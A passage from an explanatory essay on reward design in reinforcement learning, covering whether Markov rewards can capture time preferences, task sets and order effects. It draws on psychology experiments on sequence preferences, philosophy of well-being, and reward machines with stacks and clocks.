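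He also allows multipliers above 1. The usual objection is that repeating such a step forever would make the value grow without limit. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated forever, just as a chess player can't make the same opening pawn move on every turn. Suppose the cliff walker has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path each time it tries to stay high, and jumps to the low path if it slips. Even with a multiplier of 1.2 for staying high, this plan has a finite value U:

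U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80) = 182.5

### Combining objectives with different discounts

Two objectives can each have a Markov reward and a fixed discount while their combination has neither. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

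| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. If it keeps replanning, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He requires the individual objectives and their combination to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. The combination must also be indifferent whenever every objective is, and each objective must make some difference to it. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the individual values (plus a constant), with the same weights in every state. But each step multiplies the future value of objective 1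 by its own discount γ₁, that of objective 2 by γ₂, and the combined future value by a single discount γ. With weights w₁ and w₂, this requires

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. So no rule for combining objectives can meet all of these conditions if the discounts are allowed to differ.

To fix this, the agent updates the weights after each step, multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount and dividing it by the combined discount. If the combined discount is 0.9 and both weights start at 1, after one step play's weight is about 0.56 and work's is still 1. Playing again before working is now worth 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 ≈ 2.98, less than the 3 for working at once, so the agent keeps to its plan. The state needs only one extra number per objective instead of the whole history. Pitis leaves open how to choose the combined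 discount, which he considers a normative question.

This repair gives the agent's first preferences control over everything that follows, and Pitis argues that they shouldn't bind later decision-makers forever. He therefore proposes letting the influence of old preferences fade. In a variation of the example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play instead of immediate play:

| Share of the old weights kept at each step | What the agent does | Value by the first step's preferences |
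|---|---|---|
| 100% | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 90% | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0% | Plays for 5 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 2.635 |

Keeping 90% costs the first decision-maker only about 3% of the value and still lets the later preferences take over.

### When the task is a set of policies

Designers rarely have a complete ranking of lotteries in mind. Abel and colleagues consider three less demanding kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward.

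Whether a reward function can represent a set of acceptable policies depends on whether those policies must be equally good. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, has the same two actions in each, and may follow any policy except always taking the second action. Rewarding the first action makes every acceptable policy better than the unacceptable one. But if the three acceptable policies must tie, the unacceptable one ties with them, because the two policies that switch actions between states have the same combined value as the two that always repeat one action.

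A designer can always make a chosen policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this by giving a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other. The policy may still tie with others, as it does in one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Their example has two states, and the agent starts in one and can never reach the other. The only acceptable policy takes the second action in the starting state and the first action in the unreachable state. A policy that differs only in the unreachable state earns the same reward, so no reward function can make the acceptable policy strictly better.

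Bowling and colleagues reply that this task violates one of their assumptions, that preferences between policies must follow from preferences between the histories they produce. The two policies produce identical histories, so the agent must be indifferent between them. This is a good reply if goals concern what actually happens. A designer who worries that something could push the agent into the unreachable state can give that event a small probability, and rewards in that state can then distinguish the policies. The reply doesn't apply to the task of taking each action exactly once, which involves only states that the agent visits.

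Many natural tasks resemble that one. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others.

Their test for whether a reward function exists works for policies as well as trajectories. Checking every policy would be slow, since ten states with three actions each already allow 59,049 policies. The test therefore compares the acceptable policies only with their near neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state at a time, with each change an improvement. A series of changes that starts from an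 unacceptable policy must include a near neighbour before it reaches an acceptable policy. So if every acceptable policy beats all the near neighbours, it also beats every other unacceptable policy.

The test runs in polynomial time only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with a finite list of allowed rewards is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward function.

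Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from the rewards their method produces. They used the grid world with a goal and a fire, and made moves slip sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to steer in a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on policies that didn't quite match. Faster learning with the designed reward is expected, because the designers had to know the acceptable policies to compute it.

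### Using several rewards at once

Some tasks that a single reward function cannot represent can be represented with several. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives each step a list of rewards and calls a policy acceptable if its discounted total for each reward reaches a set minimum. In one example, two states alternate, and the task is to take one of two actions in one state and the other action in the other state. Miura uses two rewards for this task. The first action earns 0 on both, and the second action earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The minimums are 2 and −8 respectively, so the discounted count of second actions must lie between 2 and 8.

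With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action gives a count of 0, and always taking the second gives 10. The two acceptable policies give about 4.7 and 5.3, so only they pass. Miura proves that such a list exists for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has exactly the same discounted visit counts as an unacceptable one. The list never has to contain more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

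However, these preferences violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two policies can't be better than both. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to always take the first action or always take the second. The expected count is 5, so the gamble is acceptable even though neither policy is acceptable on its own.

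## Do people care about timing and order, and is it reasonable to?

An additive agent can optimise each undecided part of a plan separately, so an outcome that two plans share never affects which plan it prefers. Psychologists have tested this condition on people, along with the assumption that people want good things sooner, and many people's choices violate both. It is harder to tell whether these people value order itself or something that usually comes with it, such as a pleasant memory.

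### Saving the better dinner for later

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between dinner at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Among the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when the same students had to schedule both dinners, 57% put the Greek one first.

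At least 37% of these students must have made both choices, and no additive rule with a fixed weight for each date can produce both. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on a dinner in one month and in two months. Taking the French dinner early when it is the only one requires w₁ > w₂, but saving it for last requires w₂ > w₁.

The same pattern appeared when an ordinary dinner at home replaced the Greek one. Most people eat at home on most nights, so the two questions then describe almost the same choice, except that the second mentions both evenings. Someone with a settled preference about order should answer both the same way. So the wording of the question affects how much order matters to people.

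The gap between events matters too. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and one with friends:

| Dates of the two visits | Share who put the aunt first |
|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

Loewenstein and Prelec argue that no set of date weights fits these answers. If visitors put the aunt first on neighbouring weekends, the weights must rise from each weekend to the next, so week 26 should have a higher weight than now. But 25 of the 48 visitors still put the aunt first across the long gap, so the majority answers are consistent with rising weights. The argument applies only to the other 23, and only if they would also put her first on every pair of neighbouring weekends in between. Some of them may also have hoped that a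 visit to the aunt in six months would never happen.

### An outcome that both plans share

A second set of dinners gives better evidence against additivity. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday nights. When the plans had one French dinner and four dinners at home, 88% preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When a lobster dinner was added to both plans on the fifth Saturday, only 49% preferred the French dinner on the third. At least 20 of the 51 visitors must have switched, although the change was the same in both plans.

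Rewards for transitions can't explain this switch. All four plans have dinner at home on the fourth Saturday, so the lobster dinner always follows the same kind of evening. Yet it changes when people prefer to have the French dinner, which comes two or four weeks earlier.

The visitors seem to have wanted to spread their treats out. Another experiment shows how much this depends on the period people have in mind. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners, giving some no deadline and others two years. A deadline only takes options away, but the median delay before the second dinner was more than three times as long with the two-year deadline as with none. Without a deadline, people apparently had a much shorter period in mind and spread the dinners over that.

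Loewenstein and Prelec propose a formula that combines improvement and spreading. For each period t, let d_t be the utility a person would have received by then if the total were spread evenly, minus the utility they have actually received. The value of a sequence is

value = total utility + β × (sum of the d_t) + σ × (sum of the |d_t|)

A positive β favours improving sequences, and a negative σ favours even ones. For example, an even spread of either 0, 1, 2 or 1, 0, 2 would give 1 per period, so the first sequence has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, and the second has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. The first sequence, which rises steadily, is therefore better by β + σ.

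To estimate β and σ, they asked 52 people to rate all 30 orderings of five weekends: one very enjoyable (2), two moderately enjoyable (1) and two boring (0). The ordering with the highest average rating was 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, which scored 7.3 out of 10. The steady rise 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 scored 6.1, and the steady fall 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 scored 3.3. Forty people had a positive β, and 35 had a negative σ.

With the middle outcome fixed at 1, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with each person's ratings. The average was 0.38 for a single discount factor that could exceed 1, and 0.08 for one that couldn't. Some of the formula's advantage over the 0.38 comes from its extra free parameter. The formula explains the lobster switch only for people who care more about spreading than about improvement. The average estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13, and a person with those values would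 save the French dinner for the third Saturday even with the lobster to come.

A discount factor above 1 would also make people put off a single treat, but four-fifths of the students who liked French food wanted the single dinner sooner.

### Reasons to prefer improvement

These preferences don't show that people value order for its own sake. Someone who saves the French dinner for last has longer to look forward to it, and someone who sees the aunt first has less time to dread the visit. Read and Loewenstein, in *Time and Decision*, point out that discounted utility can account for such choices if it includes the pleasure of anticipation and the pain of dread. The total is still a sum of daily rewards, but each day's reward must depend on what the person expects as well as on what happens that day.

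Anticipation can't be the whole explanation, because people can also look forward to a single dinner, and most students didn't want to wait for one. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest two other causes that apply only to sequences. People get used to their current situation and feel a decline more sharply than an equal improvement, so a worsening sequence feels like a series of losses. They also tend to judge a sequence by its most recent part.

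Preferences about order may also depend on what people expect. Read and Loewenstein describe Gretchen Chapman's proposal that people want sequences like the ones they consider normal, or ones that improve slightly faster. On that account, people may prefer a rising salary because they expect salaries to rise over a career. The preference is otherwise puzzling when the total is the same, since an employee who gets more money early can save it and spend it later.

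Doubt that a later dinner will happen explains some impatience, but not the reversal. Someone who fears that a later dinner may fall through has a reason to take the French one sooner, whether or not a Greek one is also on offer.

The preference for improvement extends beyond imaginary dinners. Ariely and Loewenstein list demonstrations of it with pay, vacations, television advertisements, queues and pain. But it weakens when people stop seeing the outcomes as a single sequence. In experiments by Dan Ariely and Gal Zauberman that Read and Loewenstein summarise, people judged unpleasant noises and investment results. Dividing the sequence into five separate bursts, or asking for a judgment of each outcome, markedly reduced the preference.

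Most of Loewenstein and Prelec's questions were hypothetical, and the weekends in their rating studies were never worse than boring. They also didn't test whether people would stick to a plan that saves the best for last once they could have the best part immediately.

### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. Most found the last 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment.

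Adding up momentary pain makes the longer trial worse, because it contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice with what is now called the "peak-end" rule. People judge an episode roughly by the average of its worst and last moments, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people read series of someone else's discomfort ratings and judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The average of the worst and last ratings is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter.

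The rule also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose ratings showed a clear drop in discomfort at the end of the longer trial, 17 chose to repeat that trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no improvement, 6 chose the shorter trial and 5 chose the longer one.

This experiment compares more pain with less, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. To do that, it would have needed to give some students a trial of the same length with the milder 30 seconds at the start. The students also chose from memory. On average they remembered correctly which trial had lasted longer, but wrongly said that it had caused less discomfort overall.

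Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen another half-minute of cold water instead. A person could reasonably accept extra pain in exchange for a better memory, for example if a bad memory would keep them from having a medical test they need. But no student mentioned such a reason.

The mistake raises a question for doctors, who could give patients a better memory of a painful procedure by prolonging it with a milder ending. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this in advance, but that most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. They don't think it is obvious which preference a doctor should respect.

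### Dividing a delay

People also judge the same delay differently depending on how it is divided. Suppose someone wants 20% more money for any six-month wait, so they would want 120 in six months instead of 100 today. Over two such waits in a row, the 100 becomes 144. But when the same person considers the whole year at once, 130 is enough. This is called subadditive discounting: the total discount over a delay is greater when the delay is divided into parts. Read (2001) found strong evidence of it in all three choice experiments in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*

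Subadditive discounting rules out any model that gives each date a weight, including the hyperbolic formula as well as a fixed discount factor. In such a model, the ratio between the weights for today and a year from now equals the ratio for the first six months times the ratio for the second six months, so dividing the year makes no difference to the total discount. This is still true if people doubt that later payments will arrive, as long as the doubt depends only on the date, because it then only changes the weights.

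Read's finding offers another explanation for evidence usually taken to support hyperbolic discounting. If people are less impatient per month over a year than over a month, the reason could be that the year extends further into the future or that it is a longer interval. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to compare intervals of the same length that start at different times. Read found no evidence that impatience declines with delay.

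The interpretation isn't settled. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Time*, describe the last four decades of evidence as consistently hyperbolic, including the finding that people become less impatient as intervals lengthen. Subadditive discounting also predicts that finding. Read and Roelofsma, in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, tested whether subadditivity was a side effect of asking people to choose between payments. They had people name the amount that would make two payments equally attractive, and again found strong evidence of subadditivity.

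### Cycles between dated payments

A person who discounts subadditively can have a preference cycle. Suppose the person above can have 100 today, 119 in six months or 142 in a year. They choose 100 over 119 because they want at least 120 to wait six months. They choose 119 over 142 because they want about 143 to wait another six months. But they choose 142 over 100 because they want only 130 to wait a full year.

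Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, report cycles in an experiment with such choices and propose a simpler cause. They suggest that people take the larger payment if the difference in amounts is large enough, and otherwise take the earlier one. With a threshold of 30, this rule produces the same cycle. A person takes 100 over 119 and 119 over 142, because the differences are only 19 and 23, but takes 142 over 100, because the difference is 42.

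Cycles in a set of answers don't prove that anyone has circular preferences. If a person with a perfectly transitive ranking chooses the wrong option 20% of the time, three choices between three options form a cycle 16% of the time. Pooling answers can create a cycle without any errors. Suppose three people rank the payments as follows, from best to worst:

- today, six months, a year
- six months, a year, today
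- a year, today, six months

Two of the three prefer today to six months, two prefer six months to a year, and two prefer a year to today. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although no individual's do.

Roelofsma and Read compared their results with a version of exponential discounting that includes random variation, and concluded that it couldn't explain the pattern. But that rules out only one transitive model. In *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* (2018), Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues fitted 20 models of noisy or varying choice to each of 61 people separately, using six sets of payments. People differed from one another, and the same person often answered differently from one set to another, but the team found no systematic violations of transitivity.

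*Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference* (Scholten, 2017) defends a model that allows preference cycles but acknowledges a weakness in the earlier evidence for it. Participants had made each choice only once, and researchers had often pooled their answers. When another analysis used repeated choices by the same individuals, cycles were rare.

The newer results make it doubtful that cycles are common, but they don't show that cycles never occur. In the example above, the payment in a year has to be between 130 and about 143 to produce a cycle. This range would differ from person to person, so a fixed set of payments could easily miss it. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested rules like the threshold rule separately, with different people and payments.

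### Two lives with the same total

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial would probably not defend their choice once they saw what it involved, but other preferences about order survive reflection better. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares two imagined lives with the same total of momentary welfare, meaning how well things are going for the person at each time. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a happy childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Velleman expects most of us to think the improving life is better. If it is, the value of a life is more than the sum of its momentary welfare.

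Velleman thinks this judgment depends on how the earlier and later years are related, although giving more weight to later years could also explain it. In another of his examples, two people each have ten years of unhappy marriage followed by years of happiness. One divorces and happily marries someone else. The other stays, and the same marriage becomes happy because of what the couple learned from their troubles. The person who divorced regards the bad years as wasted, while the person who stayed regards them as the foundation of the later happiness.

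Both lives could have the same welfare at every age. Any rule that depends only on how much welfare there is at each age must then rank them equally. Weighted sums are rules of this kind, and so is Loewenstein and Prelec's formula, even though it isn't additive. Velleman thinks the second life may still be better, because later events can change what earlier ones contributed to the person's life.

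He concludes that a person's welfare at a time and the welfare of their whole life are separate kinds of value, and that we can't calculate the second from the first. He argues that this is because people can care about their lives as wholes as well as about the present moment. He thinks that a cow can't, and that its good and bad moments therefore don't add up to a better or worse life for it.

A sceptic can use the experiments against him. People may like the improving life because they judge it by its ending, as the students did with the cold water. They may also find it hard to imagine the two lives as equal, since they will probably include regret about what has been lost when they picture the unhappy old age, and pride when they picture the happy one. The improving life would then seem better because its imagined total is higher.

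This objection weakens the example of the first pair of lives more than the example of the marriages. The two lives in the marriage example end equally happily, so judging a life by its ending can't favour either. The second person's satisfaction at having saved the marriage might give that life a higher total, but we can suppose that the first person is equally satisfied at having found someone new. Some people will still prefer the second life, and others will see no reason to prefer either. We can't tell who is right from the experiments on dinners and cold water.

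### Counting achievement when it occurs

A defender of additivity can accept that the improving life is better and argue that Velleman has left something out of the sum. Suppose each life has four stages, with welfare of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the improving life and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the declining one. Both add up to 20. But the late success in the improving life rewards years of effort, and such an achievement is good in itself. If we add 3 for it when the success comes, the improving life totals 23.

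Velleman can reply that the lives were supposed to be equal with every good included. We can make them equal again by removing 3 units of pleasure from the improving life's last stage. Someone who now thinks the lives are equally good can remain an additivist, but someone who still prefers the improving life can do so only by finding another good to add. If there is always another good to add, no judgment about lives could count against additivity.

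The answer depends on what kind of good achievement is. If it is a feeling, such as pride in a saved marriage, we can count it when the person feels it, without checking what happened earlier. But a person who wrongly believes that their effort saved the marriage feels just as proud, so this view counts real and imagined achievements equally.

Achievement could instead require that the earlier effort actually led to the later success. This fits our judgments better, but the value of the success then depends on the past. Imagine two people who enjoy the same success for ten years, with the same thoughts and feelings. One worked for it, and the other got it by luck and falsely remembers working for it. On this view, the ten years add more to the life of the person who worked for the success.

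The total is still a sum, but the value of each stage now depends on other stages. As Bowling and colleagues' construction showed, any utility function can be written as a sum if rewards may depend on the whole history. Saying that the value of a life is additive in this sense therefore doesn't rule out any view about which lives are better.

It is also unclear when the value of redeemed effort should count. We could add it to the later success or to the earlier years of work, and an undiscounted total is the same either way. But if we add it to the earlier years, how well someone's life was going at thirty may depend on what happens when they are sixty.

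Additivity is a substantive claim if its defenders first say which goods count and how to recognise them. They might count achievement, knowledge and lasting relationships, but not an upward trend in itself. On this view, if two lives contain the same achievements and differ only in whether good luck came early or late, neither is better. Velleman might agree, because he values the connections between events rather than the upward trend itself. Someone who still prefers late luck would have to say why, and couldn't cite the pleasure of looking forward to it if the total already includes that pleasure.

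## Can adding time and history to the state solve the problem?

Any utility function can be written as a sum of rewards if the rewards may depend on the whole history, so a designer has to decide how much of the past to put into the state. Including all of it always works but is rarely practical, and often adding a single bit or a clock is enough.

### Why the whole history is always enough

Let h₀ be the empty history and h₁, h₂, …, hₙ the history after each step. In the construction by Bowling and colleagues, where each reward is the change in utility that a step brings, the rewards add up to

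[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀)

This is a telescoping sum: every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Since u(h₀) is 0, only the utility of the final history remains. The construction also works with a discount factor g if the designer divides the reward for step k by g^(k − 1) to cancel the discount.

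These rewards become Markov if the state is the entire history so far. But with two options at each step, there are 2,047 possible histories of up to ten steps and more than two million of up to twenty. The agent also never returns to a state within an episode, so nothing it learns on its first visit to a room applies to its second.

### One bit for asking and entering

The visitor who wants to ask before entering needs far less. Suppose the state records where the visitor is and whether they have asked. The three original states (W, A and E) become five, because the visitor can be in W or E with or without having asked, but can't be in A without asking. The trips back to W earn nothing, and the trips out earn these rewards:

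| Where the visitor is | Reward for asking | Reward for entering |
|---|---|---|
| W, has not asked | 0.2 | −4 |
| W, has asked | 0 | 0.8 |

Without any discounting, the four double trips are now worth:

| Trajectory | Value |
|---|---|
| Ask, then ask | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Ask, then enter | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 |
| Enter, then ask | −4 + 0.2 = −3.8 |
| Enter, then enter | −4 − 4 = −8 |

Asking and then entering is best by a wide margin. The rewards also rank the choices correctly after a mistake, which a varying discount could not do. A visitor who has entered without asking now does better to ask late than to enter again.

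The agent must also see the bit. Suppose the designer tracks whether the agent has asked and gives the rewards above, but the agent knows only that it is in W. It must then use the same rule on both trips, though the rule may be to choose at random with fixed probabilities. Its best rule is to ask both times, which gets 0.2 instead of 1.

Whether the bit resets depends on the host. If one permission covers every later visit, the bit stays on once the visitor has asked. If each visit needs its own permission, the bit switches off when the visitor enters.

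One bit gets the order right but doesn't reproduce every utility the visitor might have. On the visitor's original scale, entering and then asking was worth −3, not −3.8, because a late request earned 1 and an early one only 0.2. The bit is off when either request is made, so it can't be used to distinguish them, but adding a second bit for "has entered" solves this.

There is an exact test for whether two histories, h and h′, can share a state in an undiscounted sum. They must end in the same place, and every continuation f must add the same amount of utility to both:

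u(h·f) − u(h) = u(h′·f) − u(h′)

If two histories share a state, the rewards from then on are the same, so the condition must hold. If the condition holds for two histories, it still holds after the same next step is added to both, so they never need separate states later. When every pair of histories that end in the same place meets the condition, the agent needs no memory, which is the additive case described earlier.

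### Clocks and timers

A reward function can represent a deadline only if the state includes the time. Suppose the agent must reach G by step 30, and the state records its position and the number of steps so far. A reward of 1 for arriving by step 30 and 0 for arriving later makes all on-time arrivals equally good. Of the two routes compared earlier, the one that certainly arrives at step 20 is now worth 1. The one that arrives at step 5 or step 40 with equal probability is worth 0.5, so the agent no longer takes it.

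The clock multiplies the number of states by roughly the length of the deadline. With a deadline of 30 steps, the clock needs 32 readings (0 to 30, and one for "too late"), so a grid of 100 squares becomes 3,200 states. Every time after the deadline can share the last reading, so the number of states stays finite even if the agent runs forever.

For the patient who must leave six hours between doses, the state needs only a timer that restarts at each dose. The timer can stop at six, so with hourly steps it has seven possible values, zero to six. If the patient also wants tea at four every day, the state needs a 24-hour clock as well, and the two together create 168 (7 × 24) versions of every position.

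Recording the order of many events takes far more states than recording only which ones have happened. For ten events, there are 1,024 combinations of which have happened so far, but 9,864,101 possibilities if the state also records the order in which they first happened. Most tasks depend on only a small part of this information.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a compact way to keep only the part of the history that a task needs. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of internal states according to rules. It has a starting state and may have end states that finish the task. After each step in the world, a labelling function outputs the events that have just happened, such as "picked up coffee". The machine's current state and these events determine its next state and the reward.

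In their example, a robot has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

Suppose the robot goes to the office, then to the coffee, then back to the office. On the first visit to the office, the machine stays in "no coffee yet" and the reward is 0. When the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to "has coffee" and the reward is again 0. On the second visit, the robot earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. The same move into the office earned different rewards, but each reward depends only on the robot's position, its move and the machine's state. The combined process is therefore an ordinary Markov decision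 process, and standard learning methods apply.

This machine ignores an early visit to the office, so the robot can still succeed afterwards. But a host may not forgive a visitor who enters without asking. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses machines with a rejecting state for failures that the agent can't undo. A machine for "ask before entering" then moves to the rejecting state if the agent enters before asking.

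A learner that knows the machine can also learn more from each step. If the robot walks into the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but its learning algorithm can use the machine to infer that the same move with coffee would have earned a reward of 1, and update its estimates for both situations. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that such methods needed less experience and produced better policies.

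### Counting without a limit

A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose a visitor makes some requests and then some entries, and should earn a reward only if the two numbers are equal. A machine with n states must be in the same state after two different numbers of requests between 0 and n, since there are n + 1 such numbers. If these are 3 and 5, the machine gives the same reward for 3 entries whether they follow 3 requests or 5, although only the first case should earn a reward.

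More generally, Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. Regular expressions are formulas built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. This limit matters less in practice if episodes have a maximum length. A machine with eleven states can count from zero to ten requests, and a machine that treats all larger numbers alike may be good enough.

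In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. The machine could add an item for each request and remove one for each entry, with no upper limit on the count. But a single stack can't keep separate counts for two houses when their requests and entries come in any order, because one house's items may lie underneath the other's.

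### Machines with clocks

An ordinary reward machine tracks the order of events but not the time between them, unless it uses a separate state for every tick. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks that measure elapsed time and that the machine can reset. A rule can then require, for example, that a clock read at most 14. The agent can also choose how long to wait before each action, and the action itself takes one unit of time.

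Their introductory example is a taxi in heavy traffic. It earns more if it drives slowly, letting more than one time unit pass for each move, but it must pick up its passenger within 14 units. If the pickup takes ten actions, the taxi can wait one unit before only four of them. After the pickup, it must drive slowly to the destination.

Where the agent waits can matter, as well as how long it waits. In another example, two trajectories pass through the same places in the same order and each take six time units. Both include a wait of one unit, but the penalty for waiting is 1 at the place where the first agent waits and 4 where the second does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trajectories are worth about 6.4 and 5.1. An ordinary reward could capture this difference with a penalty for each step that depends on the agent's location. The clocks are necessary for rules about the time between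 events.

Measuring time in whole units instead of as a real number can turn a positive total reward into a negative one. In one task, the agent earns 5 and then 7 if it waits more than zero but less than one unit before its first move. Waiting 0.1 units gives a total of about 11.1 after discounting and a small penalty for waiting. With whole units, the agent can wait only 0 or 1, and its total is about −3.7 or −4.1. With real-valued time, however, the task has no best plan, because shorter waits always raise the total toward a limit of 11.3, but a wait of zero breaks the rule.

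Roy and colleagues tested their method on the taxi and on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes. The taxi world has 500 states of its own and the lake has 64. Adding the machine and its clocks makes both much larger, though the agent visited only a small share of the combined states while learning:

| Task | Whole units: possible states | Visited | Real-valued time: possible states | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
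| Taxi, machine 1 | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, machine 3 | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Lake, machine 2 | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Lake, machine 4 | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

The real-valued versions use a finite set of cases in place of infinitely many clock readings, and favour waits very close to whole numbers. Each experiment took from about half a minute to six minutes. Many of the states in the full count can't occur. For example, a clock that starts at zero can't read 12 after one short move. The full count therefore overstates how much computation a clock adds, at least in small worlds like these.

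Over ten runs, agents earned significantly higher rewards when the algorithm also learned from imagined versions of each step with different clock readings and waiting times. Roy and colleagues also report higher rewards with timed machines than with ordinary ones. That comparison is less informative because the agents with ordinary machines also couldn't choose to wait, which may explain their lower rewards.

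### Rewards that come too late

A machine can describe a task correctly but give rewards that an agent can't reliably learn from. Roy and colleagues gave the taxi three timed tasks in a row: pick up the passenger after at least 12 units, visit a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within another 15. When the only reward was 1 for completing everything, the agent didn't reliably learn to meet all three conditions. It did learn when it also earned rewards for meeting the conditions along the way.

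This keeps the set of successful trajectories the same but may change the ranking of risky plans, although Roy and colleagues say that it leaves the specification unchanged. Suppose there are three conditions and meeting each one earns 1. A plan that always meets the first two but never the third is worth 2. A plan that has a 60% chance of meeting all three, and otherwise meets none, is worth 1.8. The agent therefore prefers the first plan, which never completes the task. Under the original reward, the first plan is worth 0 and the second is worth 0.6, so the agent would prefer the second.

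### Choosing what to remember

Another problem is that someone has to write the labelling function. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, argue that this keeps people from using reward machines with most existing environments. The function must be specific enough for the current task and general enough for the next one. They also point out that a machine can't reward an agent for reaching a particular square unless the function reports an event there. This applies to the simple machines they consider, which output a number. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' general version, the machine outputs a Markov reward function instead, so one machine state is enough for any Markov task.

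Krug and Neider's own machines read the environment's state directly, with rules such as "the horizontal position is greater than 5". Their algorithm can also learn the machine:

1. It starts with a machine that has only one state.
2. It compares the rewards this machine predicts with those the agent receives.
3. When they differ, it stores the trajectory as a counterexample.
4. It then looks for a new machine that fits all the counterexamples so far and starts learning again.

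In the reported experiments, the new methods matched existing reward-machine methods and beat standard reinforcement learning. The user still has to supply candidate rules or templates.

Noise makes this kind of search harder. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe a miner who must find equipment, then ore, then a market, where platinum earns about 1.1 and gold about 1. If prices fluctuate, a learner that requires an exact fit may find no suitable machine or build a huge one that treats every fluctuation as an effect of the past. Their machines output probability distributions instead of fixed rewards. The algorithm needs an upper limit on the size of the noise, and the noise must not completely hide the differences between rewards.

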